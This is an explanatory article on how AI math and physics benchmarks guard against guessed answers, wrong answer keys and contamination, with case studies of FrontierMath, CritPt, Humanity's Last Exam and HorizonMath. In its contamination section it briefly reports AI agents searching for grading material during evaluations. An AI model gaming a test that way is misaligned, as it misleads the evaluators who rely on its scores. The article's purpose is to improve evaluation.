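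When an item asks for an exact expression, a solver may be able to **recognize a constant from its digits**. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... is 1.644934..., which many mathematicians would recognize as π²/6 without proving anything. Software can do the same for less familiar numbers by comparing them with a long list of formulas. If it tries a million formulas, it should find about a thousand accidental matches to a number known to three digits, but almost certainly none to a number known to 15. The designer can therefore choose a quantity that is hard to compute precisely, or one whose exact form contains large coefficients that no such list would include. HorizonMath, a benchmark of unsolved problems, has explicit rules against constants that a solver has merely fitted.

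Finally, a solver may look the answer up. Schmitt and colleagues describe a model that, while working on the stable-graph problem, tried to find the sequence in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public database that lists sequences by their first few terms. A designer can search for the answer in advance and change the problem if it turns up. Comparing scores with and without web search is less conclusive. GPT-5 scored 51.9% on the final-answer part of IMProofBench without tools and 60.3% with web search alone, but some of that gain may have come from finding a useful theorem, which is a normal part of research.

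### How o3-mini solved FrontierMath problems

In 2025, Epoch AI investigated how o3-mini-high reached its answers on FrontierMath. OpenAI ran the model on some of the problems and shared 29 of its full reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working toward an answer. Fourteen mathematicians reviewed the traces. The model had answered 13 of the 29 problems correctly.

The reviewers rated how closely each of these 13 solutions followed the intended route. Most received the top rating, but a substantial minority involved some "cheesing", Epoch AI's term for essentially guessing an answer without doing all the intended reasoning. In one case, the model used informal reasoning to reach a correct conjecture, then applied it to get the right answer without trying to prove it. One mathematician called the model a "vibes-based inductive reasoner" that looked for easy experiments to get started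 on a problem.

FrontierMath's organizers had already rejected problems that looked easy to guess, so this result suggests that designers can badly underestimate g. If g were 1%, we would expect a model that solves nearly half the problems to have reasoned its way to about 99% of its correct answers. Epoch AI's summary gives no exact count of the cheesed solutions, but if there were four, the model properly solved 9 of the 29 problems and found the answers to 4 of the other 20 by a shortcut, which implies a g of 20%.

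That figure would still exaggerate how much was luck. The model had to understand the problem and find the right conjecture, which is mathematical work even without the proof. The sample is also small, and Epoch AI didn't have all the traces from OpenAI's run, so 13 out of 29 isn't a reliable success rate.

Grading only the final answer also missed good work. About 18% of the wrong attempts came very close, including one on partitions (ways of writing a whole number as a sum) in which the model only had to add up its results. But about three-quarters of the traces contained hallucinations, often misremembered terms and formulas, and these did not affect the model's score if its final answer was right.

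OpenAI has replaced o3-mini, and the share of shortcuts may be different for current models. It won't necessarily be smaller, since a model that is better at finding true conjectures is also better at getting answers without proofs.

### CritPt

Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* that elegant results in physics often take familiar values such as 0, 1/2 or π, whatever system or derivation they come from. Very different materials can share the same "universal" number. A model can therefore analyze a system incorrectly and still give the right value.

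The CritPt benchmark has 71 unpublished challenges, each about the size of a warm-up project for a junior graduate student. The team also split these into 190 smaller tasks called checkpoints. More than 50 physicists wrote the challenges, and each challenge took over 40 hours of expert work on average. Final answers usually include at least one quantity specific to the system, such as a decimal to several places, a large integer, or an expression that depends on the number of dimensions. The team also chose quantities for which sound and faulty reasoning give different results.

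The one challenge with a public solution, for example, concerns a code that stores two logical qubits in four physical ones so that a quantum computer can detect errors. Each two-qubit gate in the circuit goes wrong with probability p, and 15 different errors are then equally likely. The first checkpoint is to calculate how closely the output of a two-gate circuit matches the intended state. The correct answer is (1 − 12p/15)², because three of the 15 errors leave the state unchanged. A solver who overlooks this would get (1 − p)², the chance that neither gate goes wrong, which is an obvious guess but receives no credit.

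The full challenge uses a longer circuit and discards every run in which the code detects an error. The answer is 1 minus a ratio of two polynomials, with nine coefficients to find, one of which is 253,952/50,625. An informed guesser can work out that the answer must equal 1 when p = 0. It also can't drop in proportion to p when p is small, because the circuit detects any single harmful error. When p = 15/16, the errors make the qubits completely random, so the answer must equal 1/4. These constraints help check a proposed answer, but they are far from enough to determine all nine coefficients.

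To keep solvers from finding answers online, contributors changed published results, applied known methods to new systems, or asked for intermediate steps that papers leave out. With a code interpreter, GPT-5 scored 10.6% on the 70 challenges whose solutions are private. Adding web search raised this to 12.6%, a gain of between one and two challenges.

The checker also makes answers harder to guess. If an answer has several parts, all of them must be right. In the rare cases where contributors needed yes/no questions, they asked a related set and gave credit only if every answer was correct. For numerical answers, the experts set a tolerance for each problem, and a looser tolerance makes guessing easier. Suppose a solver knows only that a number lies between 1 and 10. If the checker accepts anything within 1% of the correct answer, about 115 guesses would cover the whole range, so each has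 a nearly 1% chance of being accepted. For exact results, the checker requires 12 significant digits by default, so a guess of this kind has almost no chance.

A public grading server could have let developers test one guess after another. Zhu and colleagues' server therefore accepts only complete sets of 70 answers, returns only the overall score, and allows ten submissions a day. Someone could still change one answer at a time and watch the score, but this would be slow.

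When Zhu and colleagues published CritPt in 2025, the best score without tools was GPT-5's 5.7%. The *CritPt Benchmark* results page from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, now lists 35.7% as the best score on the original dataset, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An expert audit suggests that CritPt is closer to saturation than this score makes it look.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) reports that physicists re-examined six benchmarks, including CritPt, and corrected or removed the flawed questions and answer keys. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94.4% of the 54 CritPt challenges they kept. It had scored 32% on the original version, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did no better, according to *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026). The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that, of 250 answers in the audit that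 the benchmarks had marked wrong, only 12 were genuine physics errors by the models.

The two CritPt scores aren't directly comparable, because the corrected one counts a challenge as solved if any of four tries is right. But if g is near 1%, four tries would give a guesser only about a 4% chance per challenge, so guessing can't explain a score of 94.4%. The answers seem to be hard to guess, as intended, and flaws in the benchmark seem to have hidden how many challenges the models could solve. Complicated answers may even have contributed to the flaws, since whoever writes a formula with nine coefficients can get any of them wrong.

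CritPt now has a corrected version. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, seven frontier models all solved the same 30 of its 70 challenges in each of five attempts when it came out. Each model therefore scored at least 43%, but it had a code tool and up to 50 turns per challenge, which the company doesn't provide on the original version. The company now uses only the other 40 in its overall index. Solving a challenge in all 35 attempts can't be luck, but it could come from a shortcut that works every time.

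### Testing an item for guessability

Before using an item, a designer can estimate g by asking models for the answer without a derivation. The simplest way is to turn off all tools, set reasoning effort as low as possible, and ask for a final answer immediately. The designer repeats this many times with several models and notes the most common answers. A common wrong answer is a good sign, because it means the natural guess is wrong. If the most common answer is correct, the item needs more work.

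Showing that g is small takes many tries. If g were 1%, a model would miss 300 times in a row with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So 300 straight misses support the claim that g is below 1% at roughly the usual 95% confidence level, while 20 misses are very weak evidence for it.

Next, the designer can add the values for a few small cases to the prompt, then let the model run code, and then let it search the web, each time asking only for its best guess. If the success rate jumps after one of these additions, the designer knows which shortcut to block. Asking for the ten most likely answers also shows how much a solver would gain from several tries.

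A correct answer in such a test may be a guess, but a strong model may also have solved the problem without writing anything down. One way to tell the difference is to write a twin item that looks the same and has the same small cases but a different answer. A model that gives the obvious answer to both is probably following the pattern.

CritPt's published results include something close to this test. Zhu and colleagues ran three models without a separate reasoning phase: GPT-4o, Llama-4 Maverick, and GPT-5 with its reasoning set to minimal. Each attempted the 70 challenges five times and failed all 350 attempts. On the simpler checkpoints, they scored between 1.7% and 2.6%. This is good evidence that a weak model can't guess the answers, but much weaker evidence about current models, which can derive more of the constraints and narrow down the possibilities.

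Removing every item that a particular model guesses correctly could bias the test against that model. Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of expert-written questions, selected its questions partly by testing them on six models, including GPT-4o and o1. Artificial Analysis discourages comparing those six with other models on the test, since the selection may have put them at a disadvantage. IMProofBench lets question writers try out drafts on GPT-5.5 up to 20 times a day, but the model's success or failure doesn't decide which questions the benchmark accepts. Designers can avoid most of the problem by using models that the test won't rank to filter out guessable items.

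### Scoring rules that discourage guessing

Most tests give a wrong answer the same score as no answer, so a solver loses nothing by guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and a blank scores 0. A solver who is right with probability p can expect p − c(1 − p) points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the solver is more than 50% sure if the penalty is 1 point, or more than 90% sure if it is 9 points.

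If g is 1%, a penalty of about a hundredth of a point is enough to deter wild guesses. But the model in Epoch AI's review that relied on an unproved conjecture may have been quite confident in it. If it was 95% sure, the penalty would have to exceed 19 points to deter it from answering, and a penalty that large would also discourage honest solvers who worry about arithmetic slips.

In AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, a wrong answer loses points, and declining to answer neither adds nor deducts points. First Proof, which asks for written proofs, also uses negative scoring.

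A penalty for wrong answers works only if the model responds to it. Schmitt and colleagues found that models almost never declined to answer, even on open research problems and even though users would strongly prefer an admission of failure to a convincing but wrong proof. A score with penalties therefore partly measures how well a model detects its own errors. This is worth measuring, but it makes the score harder to interpret as a measure of mathematical ability, so it helps to also report the numbers of correct, wrong and blank answers.

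Another approach is to require a model to answer the same question correctly more than once. Artificial Analysis does this in a data-analysis test, where a model gets credit for a question only if it is right in all five attempts. If each guess has a chance g of being right and the guesses are independent, the chance of passing by luck is g⁵, so a 10% chance falls to one in 100,000. A model that makes the same lucky guess every time would still pass.

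The most drastic proposal would let the model choose which items to answer and give it zero for the whole test if it submits any wrong answer. The hope is that the model would then submit only answers it had proved, turning a final-answer test into a test of proof without anyone having to read or formalize the proofs.

Under the rule, a model needs to be right with probability 0.95^(1/100), or about 99.95%, on each answer to have a 95% chance of getting through 100 submissions without an error. That is roughly one error in 2,000 answers. A model that is right 99% of the time would score zero in 63% of its runs and 100 in the rest, so a single run would be a poor measure of its ability. A model that submits one easy answer would also rank above a model that gets 99 out of 100 right.

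It also doesn't require proof. Suppose a model has already decided to submit n answers and is considering one more. If the extra answer is right with probability p, adding it multiplies the expected score by p(n + 1)/n, so it is worth submitting whenever p is above n/(n + 1). This threshold is 90% with nine answers already chosen and 99% with 99. A model that has checked a conjecture in thousands of cases may well be that confident without a proof.

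The answer key would have to be as reliable as the model. If 1% of the key's answers were wrong, a perfect mathematician who answered 100 items would have a 37% chance of avoiding a score of zero.

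## Getting the answer key right and keeping it secret

When the stored answer to an item is wrong, the checker rejects correct answers. This has little visible effect on scores while models are weak. Suppose 10 of 100 stored answers are wrong. A model that can solve 10% of the items loses about one point. A model that can solve 90% of them loses nine, and of the 19 items it appears to fail, ten have a wrong stored answer.

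### Why the hardest items have the most errors

Any competent reader can check the answer to an easy problem by solving it, but few people can do that for a research problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* estimates that problems in its hardest tier can take experts weeks to solve. At one week each, re-solving the tier's original 50 problems would take about a year of expert time, and no single mathematician knows all the fields involved. Reviewers are therefore tempted to read the author's solution instead, which makes it easy to repeat the author's mistake.

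An item with a wrong key also looks like a hard problem, because every model fails it. A designer who keeps only the draft items that current models fail will therefore probably raise the share of wrong keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts have wrong keys, and the models can solve 80% of the other 950. The screen discards 760 sound drafts but probably none of the faulty ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. If the models can solve 95% of the sound drafts, about half of the surviving items have a wrong key.

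### The FrontierMath audit

When FrontierMath was released, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems had fatal ambiguities, wrong answer keys or faulty checking scripts. By October 2025, when it published *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems but, to be cautious, assumed that 10% had errors.

That article tried to work out how many problems were beyond the models of the time. Between them, models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, or 57%. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved 46% at least once, and the last 16 runs added only 1.5 percentage points. The researcher then gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none of them. This plateau could reflect either a limit on the model's ability or wrong keys, since extra tries don't help when the checker rejects the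 right answer.

Errors had already turned up in FrontierMath. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* pointed out that the first public example problem contained a nonsensical formula, which apparently nobody had reported. The problem's author confirmed the mistake. In January 2026, while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems, one in the checker and one in the problem statement. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI also corrected a public example that didn't ask the question its writer had intended. Several models had given the right answer to the question as written, 281,718,171,540.

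On May 11, 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. After a human review, Epoch AI released version 2 on June 12, with 147 of the 350 problems (42%) corrected or removed.

The table lists these changes alongside GPT-5.5's scores. The version 1 scores come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), and the version 2 scores from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026).

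| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 |
| GPT-5.5 on version 1 | 51.7% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.5 on version 2 | 85.3% | 72.5% |

Epoch AI removed more than a third of the faulty Tier 4 problems but only 4% of the faulty ones in the lower tiers. The hardest problems seem harder to repair as well as to check.

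On Tiers 1–3, the errors are more than enough to explain the rise. GPT-5.5's scores correspond to 150 of 290 private problems in version 1 and 243 of 285 in version 2, a gain of 93 problems. Epoch AI had corrected 123 problems.

The Tier 4 score doubled from 35.4% to 72.5%, which is harder to explain. GPT-5.5 first solved 17 of the 48 private problems. The set then shrank to 41, and 72.5% matches 29 of 40, so one problem may have gone unscored. The model therefore solved 12 more problems than before, exactly the number that Epoch AI had corrected. For the audit to explain the whole rise, GPT-5.5 would typically have had to fail all 19 faulty problems in April and solve all 12 repaired ones in July, even though it had solved only 17 of the 29 sound ones.

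A more realistic assumption is that it solved the repaired problems at the same rate as the sound ones, 59%, which would make its new score about 59% too. The audit would then explain nearly two-thirds of the rise and leave about 14 points, or five or six problems, unexplained. Luck could account for some of these. GPT-5 Pro, for example, solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems across the two. A change in test settings between April and July could also have contributed.

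Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that every model's score rose while the rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. But the gaps between models changed. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.5's lead over Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 14.8 points in version 1 to 25.7 in version 2. If no model could score on 43% of the items in version 1, the measured gap would be 57% of the true gap. Taking 25.7 points as the true gap, that gives 14.7, close to the 14.8 measured.

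The errors also hid how close the test was to saturation. If every faulty problem rejected the right answer, a perfect solver would have scored about 57% on Tiers 1–3 of version 1. GPT-5.5 scored 51.7%, about nine-tenths of that maximum.

### Repairing Humanity's Last Exam

An audit of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which covers many subjects besides mathematics, found problems on a similar scale. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) accepted 668 of the exam's 2,500 items unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not determine whether the other 689 were valid.

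The 73% figure is not the share of faulty keys, because some of the 1,143 revised items had errors only in the written solution, which doesn't affect scoring. The score changes better indicate how many errors affected scoring. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the text-only items whose question or key had changed and 10.0 points on the whole text-only test, so the changed items must have made up about 26% of that test. The uncertain items probably include more errors.

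Among the mathematics items that failed the first check, more than 92% of the questions were sound, but 36.8% of the final answers were wrong. Among the physics items that failed, only 30% of the questions were clearly valid, and most of the others were uncertain. Mathematicians who review an item can thus often determine whether its answer key is right, but a physics question may need extra assumptions before it has a definite answer.

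The researchers worked at Alibaba, some on the team that develops its Qwen models, and two of the eight models they tested were Qwen models. There is no sign that this biased the revision in Qwen's favor. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points on the whole test, slightly less than Claude Opus 4.5's 8.8.

### Checking a key

Both audits came after developers had been citing scores for months. A designer can do most of the same work before release:

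1. A specialist solves the item without seeing the key or the author's solution. This also tests the wording, since a specialist who answers a different question has probably found an ambiguity.
2. The author derives the answer again by a method that is unlikely to repeat the first mistake. For the stable-graph item, a program could list all the graphs for g = 8 and compare the total with the formula. Working through the same list of shapes twice would not reveal a missing shape.
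3. Several strong models from different developers attempt the item, and the designer looks first at items where they agree with one another but not with the key. If three models return the same nine-digit number, either the key or the wording is probably at fault. If they return three different numbers, the item may simply be hard.
4. An expert rules on each dispute after reading both derivations, without knowing which one supports the key. The expert can correct the item, reword it, remove it, or classify it as uncertain.
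5. The designer publishes the changes under a new version number and re-tests the models that people still want to compare.

Re-testing only some models after correcting a problem can create a small bias. After correcting the faulty Tier 4 statement in January 2026, Epoch AI re-ran that problem only for models that had scored above 10% on the tier. This saved money, but weaker models had no chance to gain the point, which was worth about 2% of the total.

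Two independent reviews also allow a designer to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 60 real errors, the second finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. Together they have found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80. The second reviewer caught 30 of the first reviewer's 60, which suggests that this reviewer catches about half of all errors. If 50 errors are half, the total is about 100, and about 20 remain. In general, the estimated total is

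(errors found by the first × errors found by the second) / errors found by both.

Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. With these numbers, the usual 95% margin is about 15 on either side, so the reviewers may have missed between 4 and 35 errors.

The formula assumes that a reviewer is equally likely to find an error whether or not the other reviewer found it. But some errors are obvious to everyone and others to almost nobody, which makes the estimate too low. If there were 40 more errors that neither reviewer could detect, perhaps because both trusted the same false theorem, the reviewers would still find 60 and 50 errors, with 30 in common, and the estimate would still be 100. It is therefore best to choose reviewers with different methods, such as a specialist and an AI system. Two models with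 similar training would probably miss many of the same errors. If the reviewers cover different fields, however, they will find few of the same errors and the estimate will be too high.

Epoch AI's changelog for Tier 4 listed no further corrections by early December 2026. This is encouraging, but the known error rate of 2% in October 2025 shows that such a record proves little unless someone keeps checking for errors. With leading models scoring close to 90%, a few remaining errors would account for a large share of their failures.

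### When the tested models help correct the key

An audit that checks only the items where models disagree with the key will miss the errors they share. Suppose 100 keys are wrong, and on 10 of them the models make the same mistake as the author. The audit can find the 90 errors that lower the models' scores, but not the 10 that raise them. If all 90 are corrected, every remaining error inflates the scores. The designer can reduce this bias by also re-solving a random sample of the items where the models and the key agree.

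The models' answers may also lead an auditor to replace a correct key with a wrong one. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that one unsolved problem's author suspects models fail it because they make a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. While attempting a proof, the author had found that the truth was more subtle. If several models make the same assumption, they will give the same wrong answer, and the correct key will look suspicious.

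One revision in HLE-Verified could be open to this objection. The question was about speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked what share of the draft a model should accept when it checks its own work. The original answer was "less than 1", because drafting and checking use different calculations on a graphics chip and produce slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. But the original author may have been asking about real hardware, in which case rewording the question would have been safer than changing the answer.

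The scores on the revised items also suggest that experts may have moved the keys toward answers that models tend to give. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on items whose question or key had changed, but its overall score implies only about 24% on the others. For GPT-5.2, the figures are 52% and 40%.

More innocent explanations are possible, however. HLE's creators screened questions against earlier models, and an easy question with a wrong key would have passed that screen. Once an expert corrected the key, the question would become easy again. The unchanged part of the test also includes uncertain items, some of which may be impossible to answer correctly. The scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

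FrontierMath's similar rankings before and after the audit are evidence against a strong bias toward one company's models, but they don't rule out a bias toward all companies' models. Publishing separate scores for repaired and untouched problems would help check for this, especially on Tier 4, where the repairs alone may not be enough to explain GPT-5.5's rise. Auditors can also use models that the benchmark won't rank, hide the models' answers from the expert until he or she has solved the item, and remove an item if the only argument for a new key comes from a model.

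### Contamination and web search

A correct key is of little use if the model has seen it. *Contamination* is the presence of an item or its solution in a model's training data, or in material the model can look up during the test. If a problem is known to have been unsolved on a certain date, an evaluator can partly check for contamination by comparing that date with the model's knowledge cutoff. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 problems for *FrontierMath Erdős* that were open in August 2026. Epoch AI (2026) notes that the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model it had evaluated by October 29 was June 2026, before any of the problems had been solved. If the published cutoffs are accurate, these models can't have learned the solutions in training, but a model with web access could still find them during a test.

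FrontierMath's answers existed before the tests began, so dates can't protect them and its designers rely on secrecy. But every test sends the questions to whoever runs the model, so Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2 through the hosting company Fireworks. When a developer keeps a model's weights private, evaluators don't have that option and have to trust the developer not to reuse the questions. In 2026, some AI agents also searched for grading material during evaluations, so answer keys and grading code need to be on systems the tested model can't reach.

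Epoch AI considers web search acceptable on FrontierMath because the problems are not public and mathematicians also look up papers. Search helps on some problems. In the October 2025 comparison, ChatGPT Agent was the only system with a search tool, and it solved 14 problems that no other system had solved. Its average score on a single run was still lower than GPT-5's, at 27% against 29%.

Search can also make a problem much easier than its author intended. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a Tier 4 problem that GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve. The model had apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. Finding the preprint was useful research, but the result is weak evidence that the model could have done the skipped work. An evaluator who saves the model's searches can at least identify such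 cases.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

A *held-out set* is a set of items whose questions and answers are kept from the developers of the tested models. Most of the FrontierMath benchmark is not held out from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 original problems. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers.

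Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know that an AI company was paying for the problems. Epoch AI had agreed not to disclose OpenAI's role without permission, which it received shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch AI later acknowledged that its contract would have let it tell contributors that the sponsor was an AI company, and that it should have been more open with them.

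Epoch AI reports that for version 1, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20 Tier 4 problems entirely, but it withheld only the solutions to the remaining 53 problems in Tiers 1–3. OpenAI could therefore have solved those 53 itself or written similar ones for training.

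Epoch AI compared OpenAI's models on the two parts of each set:

| Model and problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch AI withholds the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the 20 problems withheld from OpenAI. Epoch AI concluded from the GPT-5.2 Pro result that there was no evidence the model had overfitted, or become specially adapted, to the problems OpenAI held. But seeing the solutions shouldn't lower a score, so the withheld problems were probably easier, had fewer faulty keys, or happened to suit these models. Any of these differences could also hide a benefit from access to the other problems.

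The Tiers 1–3 difference is in the direction we would expect if access helped, but it isn't statistically significant. With only 53 problems in the smaller group, the 10-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 15 points. The data fit a 20-point advantage and no advantage equally well.

A better test would compare these gaps with those of another company's model. If Google's model also scored 10 points lower on the 53 problems, those problems would simply be harder. If it scored the same on both groups, OpenAI's access would look more important.

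The wrong keys in version 1 can also be used to test for contamination. A model that returns a wrong nine-digit answer from the key has either made the same mistake as the author or seen the key. If OpenAI's models returned these wrong answers more often than other companies' models, and only on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, contamination would be the likely explanation.

The overall scores allow a rough version of this test. If models had earned nothing on the faulty problems in Tiers 1–3 and had done equally well on all the others, their version 2 scores would imply version 1 scores of 48.9% for GPT-5.5 and 34.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their actual scores were both nearly 3 points higher, at 51.7% and 36.9%, so GPT-5.5 doesn't seem to have earned more undeserved credit than Gemini. This is mild evidence that GPT-5.5 hadn't memorized the wrong keys, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI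 used the problems in other ways, such as to choose between versions of a model.

Held-out sets also help test other developers' claims. The *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model was competitive on the benchmarks DeepSeek had published, but did worse on a held-out set that CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, had committed to in advance. Contamination could explain the difference, but so could DeepSeek's choice of which benchmarks to publish.

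Keeping a test secret for years makes its errors harder to find. Outsiders could audit HLE because its questions were public, while FrontierMath's users had to wait for Epoch AI to audit its own problems. First Proof (2026), the test of written proofs, avoids this by using new problems in each round. It tested five systems between October 2 and 5, 2026, and published the problems, solutions and referee reports on October 14. The problems need to stay secret only until the test ends, after which anyone can check them for mistakes. But the organizers have to find new problems every few months, and with ten per round, one faulty problem can change a system's score by ten points.

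## Checking answers to problems nobody has solved

If a program tests a submitted object directly for the required properties, the designer doesn't need a stored answer, which could be wrong or leak, and can use problems that nobody has solved.

A Hadamard matrix, for example, is a square grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Until August 2026, nobody knew whether one with 668 rows existed. But a program can check a proposed grid by confirming that each of the 222,778 pairs of rows agrees in 334 places. Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced such a grid in a post on X, crediting two other people and Claude. Nechita (2026) reports in *New Hadamard matrices* that some colleagues were annoyed by this "one-tweet mathematics", in which the post is basically the mathematical object. But they didn't have to trust the announcement, because anyone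 with the grid could check it.

### The generator–verifier gap

For a test item with a generator–verifier gap, known algorithms should fail to find a solution even with a lot of computing power. It isn't enough for the search to be laborious, because an AI system can run long searches. The check should work even if nobody understands how the solver found the solution.

In one unsolved problem about Latin squares, a proposed example is much easier to check than to find. A Latin square of order 10 is a 10-by-10 grid in which every row and column contains each digit once. Two squares are orthogonal if laying one on top of the other produces all 100 ordered pairs of digits. Mathematicians don't know whether three squares of order 10 can all be orthogonal to one another. There are about 10³⁷ Latin squares of this size, so there are about 10¹¹¹ ways to pick three. To check a proposed trio, a program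 needs to look at only 60 rows and columns and 300 pairs of digits.

The gap lasts only until someone publishes a solution, after which a model with web search can copy it.

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) uses such gaps to build HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 problems. Ten have known solutions and serve as calibration. The other 103 had no known solution of the required kind, and they fall into three classes.

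Most problems ask for a closed form, an exact formula for a number that a computer can already approximate. One example is an integral from physics with the value 1.77425..., for which nobody had published a formula. These problems still have a partial answer key, because the checker has the digits of the answer but not the formula.

In some problems, the solver must beat a published record. One example is finding a difference triangle set, which consists of rows of increasing whole numbers that each start at 0. The differences between every two numbers in the same row must all be distinct across the whole set. The row 0, 1, 4, 6 gives the differences 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. HorizonMath asks for seven rows of six numbers with no number above 111, where the record is 112. Those rows have 105 differences, so a solution would use all but six of the whole numbers from 1 to 111.

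The remaining problems ask for an object that nobody has found and that may not exist, such as the three Latin squares.

### How HorizonMath checks a response

1. The prompt states the problem and the forbidden methods. For a closed form, it shows at most five significant figures of the number.
2. The model writes a Python function that returns a formula or an object.
3. A model grader, Gemini 3.1 Flash, reads the code for a closed form and rejects forbidden methods, such as calculating an integral numerically, adding up a long series, or typing in the digits.
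4. A program compares the formula's value with the reference value to 20 decimal digits, or fewer if Wang and colleagues have verified fewer. For a record, it measures the object and requires a strict improvement. For an object not known to exist, it checks every required property.

The model grader is necessary because the question usually tells the solver how to calculate the number. Code that simply evaluates the integral would match every digit without discovering anything.

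Agreement to 20 digits is strong evidence for a formula only if the solver didn't have too many formulas to choose from. If a solver tries M formulas whose values spread fairly evenly around the target, the expected number that match it to d digits by accident is about M/10^d.

| Formulas tried | Accidental matches to 5 digits | To 10 digits | To 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 0.0001 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
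| 1 trillion | 10 million | 100 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 10²⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 10 billion | 1 |

A solver can get 10²⁰ formulas more easily than it sounds. If a formula contains a fraction p/q, and p and q can each have up to ten digits, there are about 10²⁰ ways to choose them. A formula with 20 adjustable digits can therefore match almost any 20-digit number. For the physics integral, GPT-5.4 Pro proposed

Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π,

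where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This contains only a few small numbers and agrees with the integral to 140 digits, so an accident is out of the question. Wang and colleagues also derived it from the integral.

Showing only five digits makes fitting harder, but a model that can run code can often calculate more itself. The table shows how many of each model's solutions passed the whole process, and how many more agreed numerically but used a forbidden method.

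| Model | Accepted | Numerical match, forbidden method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 13 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 10 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 8 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 6 |
| GLM 5.1 | 2 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 4 |

If HorizonMath had used only its numerical test, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex could have scored 60 and GPT-5.4 Pro 51, while the actual leader would have come third with 29. The scores therefore depend heavily on the model grader, even though it has no known answers to compare submissions with.

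Wang and colleagues report that the grader caught every unacceptable solution, but some of their examples suggest that the numerical test was sometimes loose. One rejected formula ended in "+ π/104". Choosing the number 104 lets a solver adjust only about three digits, far too few to fit a 20-digit target, so the reference value for that problem may have had few verified digits. If it had six, a solver could expect an accidental match after trying a million formulas.

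Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the grader may also reject correct formulas. Its instructions list large unexplained coefficients as a sign of fitting. The correct CritPt answer with the coefficient 253,952/50,625 might fail that test unless the grader identified 50,625 as 15⁴.

### HorizonMath's results

GPT-5.6 Sol Max solved 7 of the 10 calibration problems and 6 of the 103 open ones, with one attempt at each. GPT-5.4 Pro had already solved three of those six. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight models solved none of the open problems. Experts confirmed all six new results, four closed forms and two records.

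The two records were reached in different ways. One problem asks for an arrangement of 128 thin triangles, each pointing in a slightly different direction, that covers as little area as possible. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, reached an area of 0.1148 in 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro later reduced it to 0.1091. GPT-5.4 Pro's code starts from five arrangements and improves them with small numerical adjustments. Wang and colleagues wanted problems that resist numerical optimization, so this one seems to have been easier than they intended.

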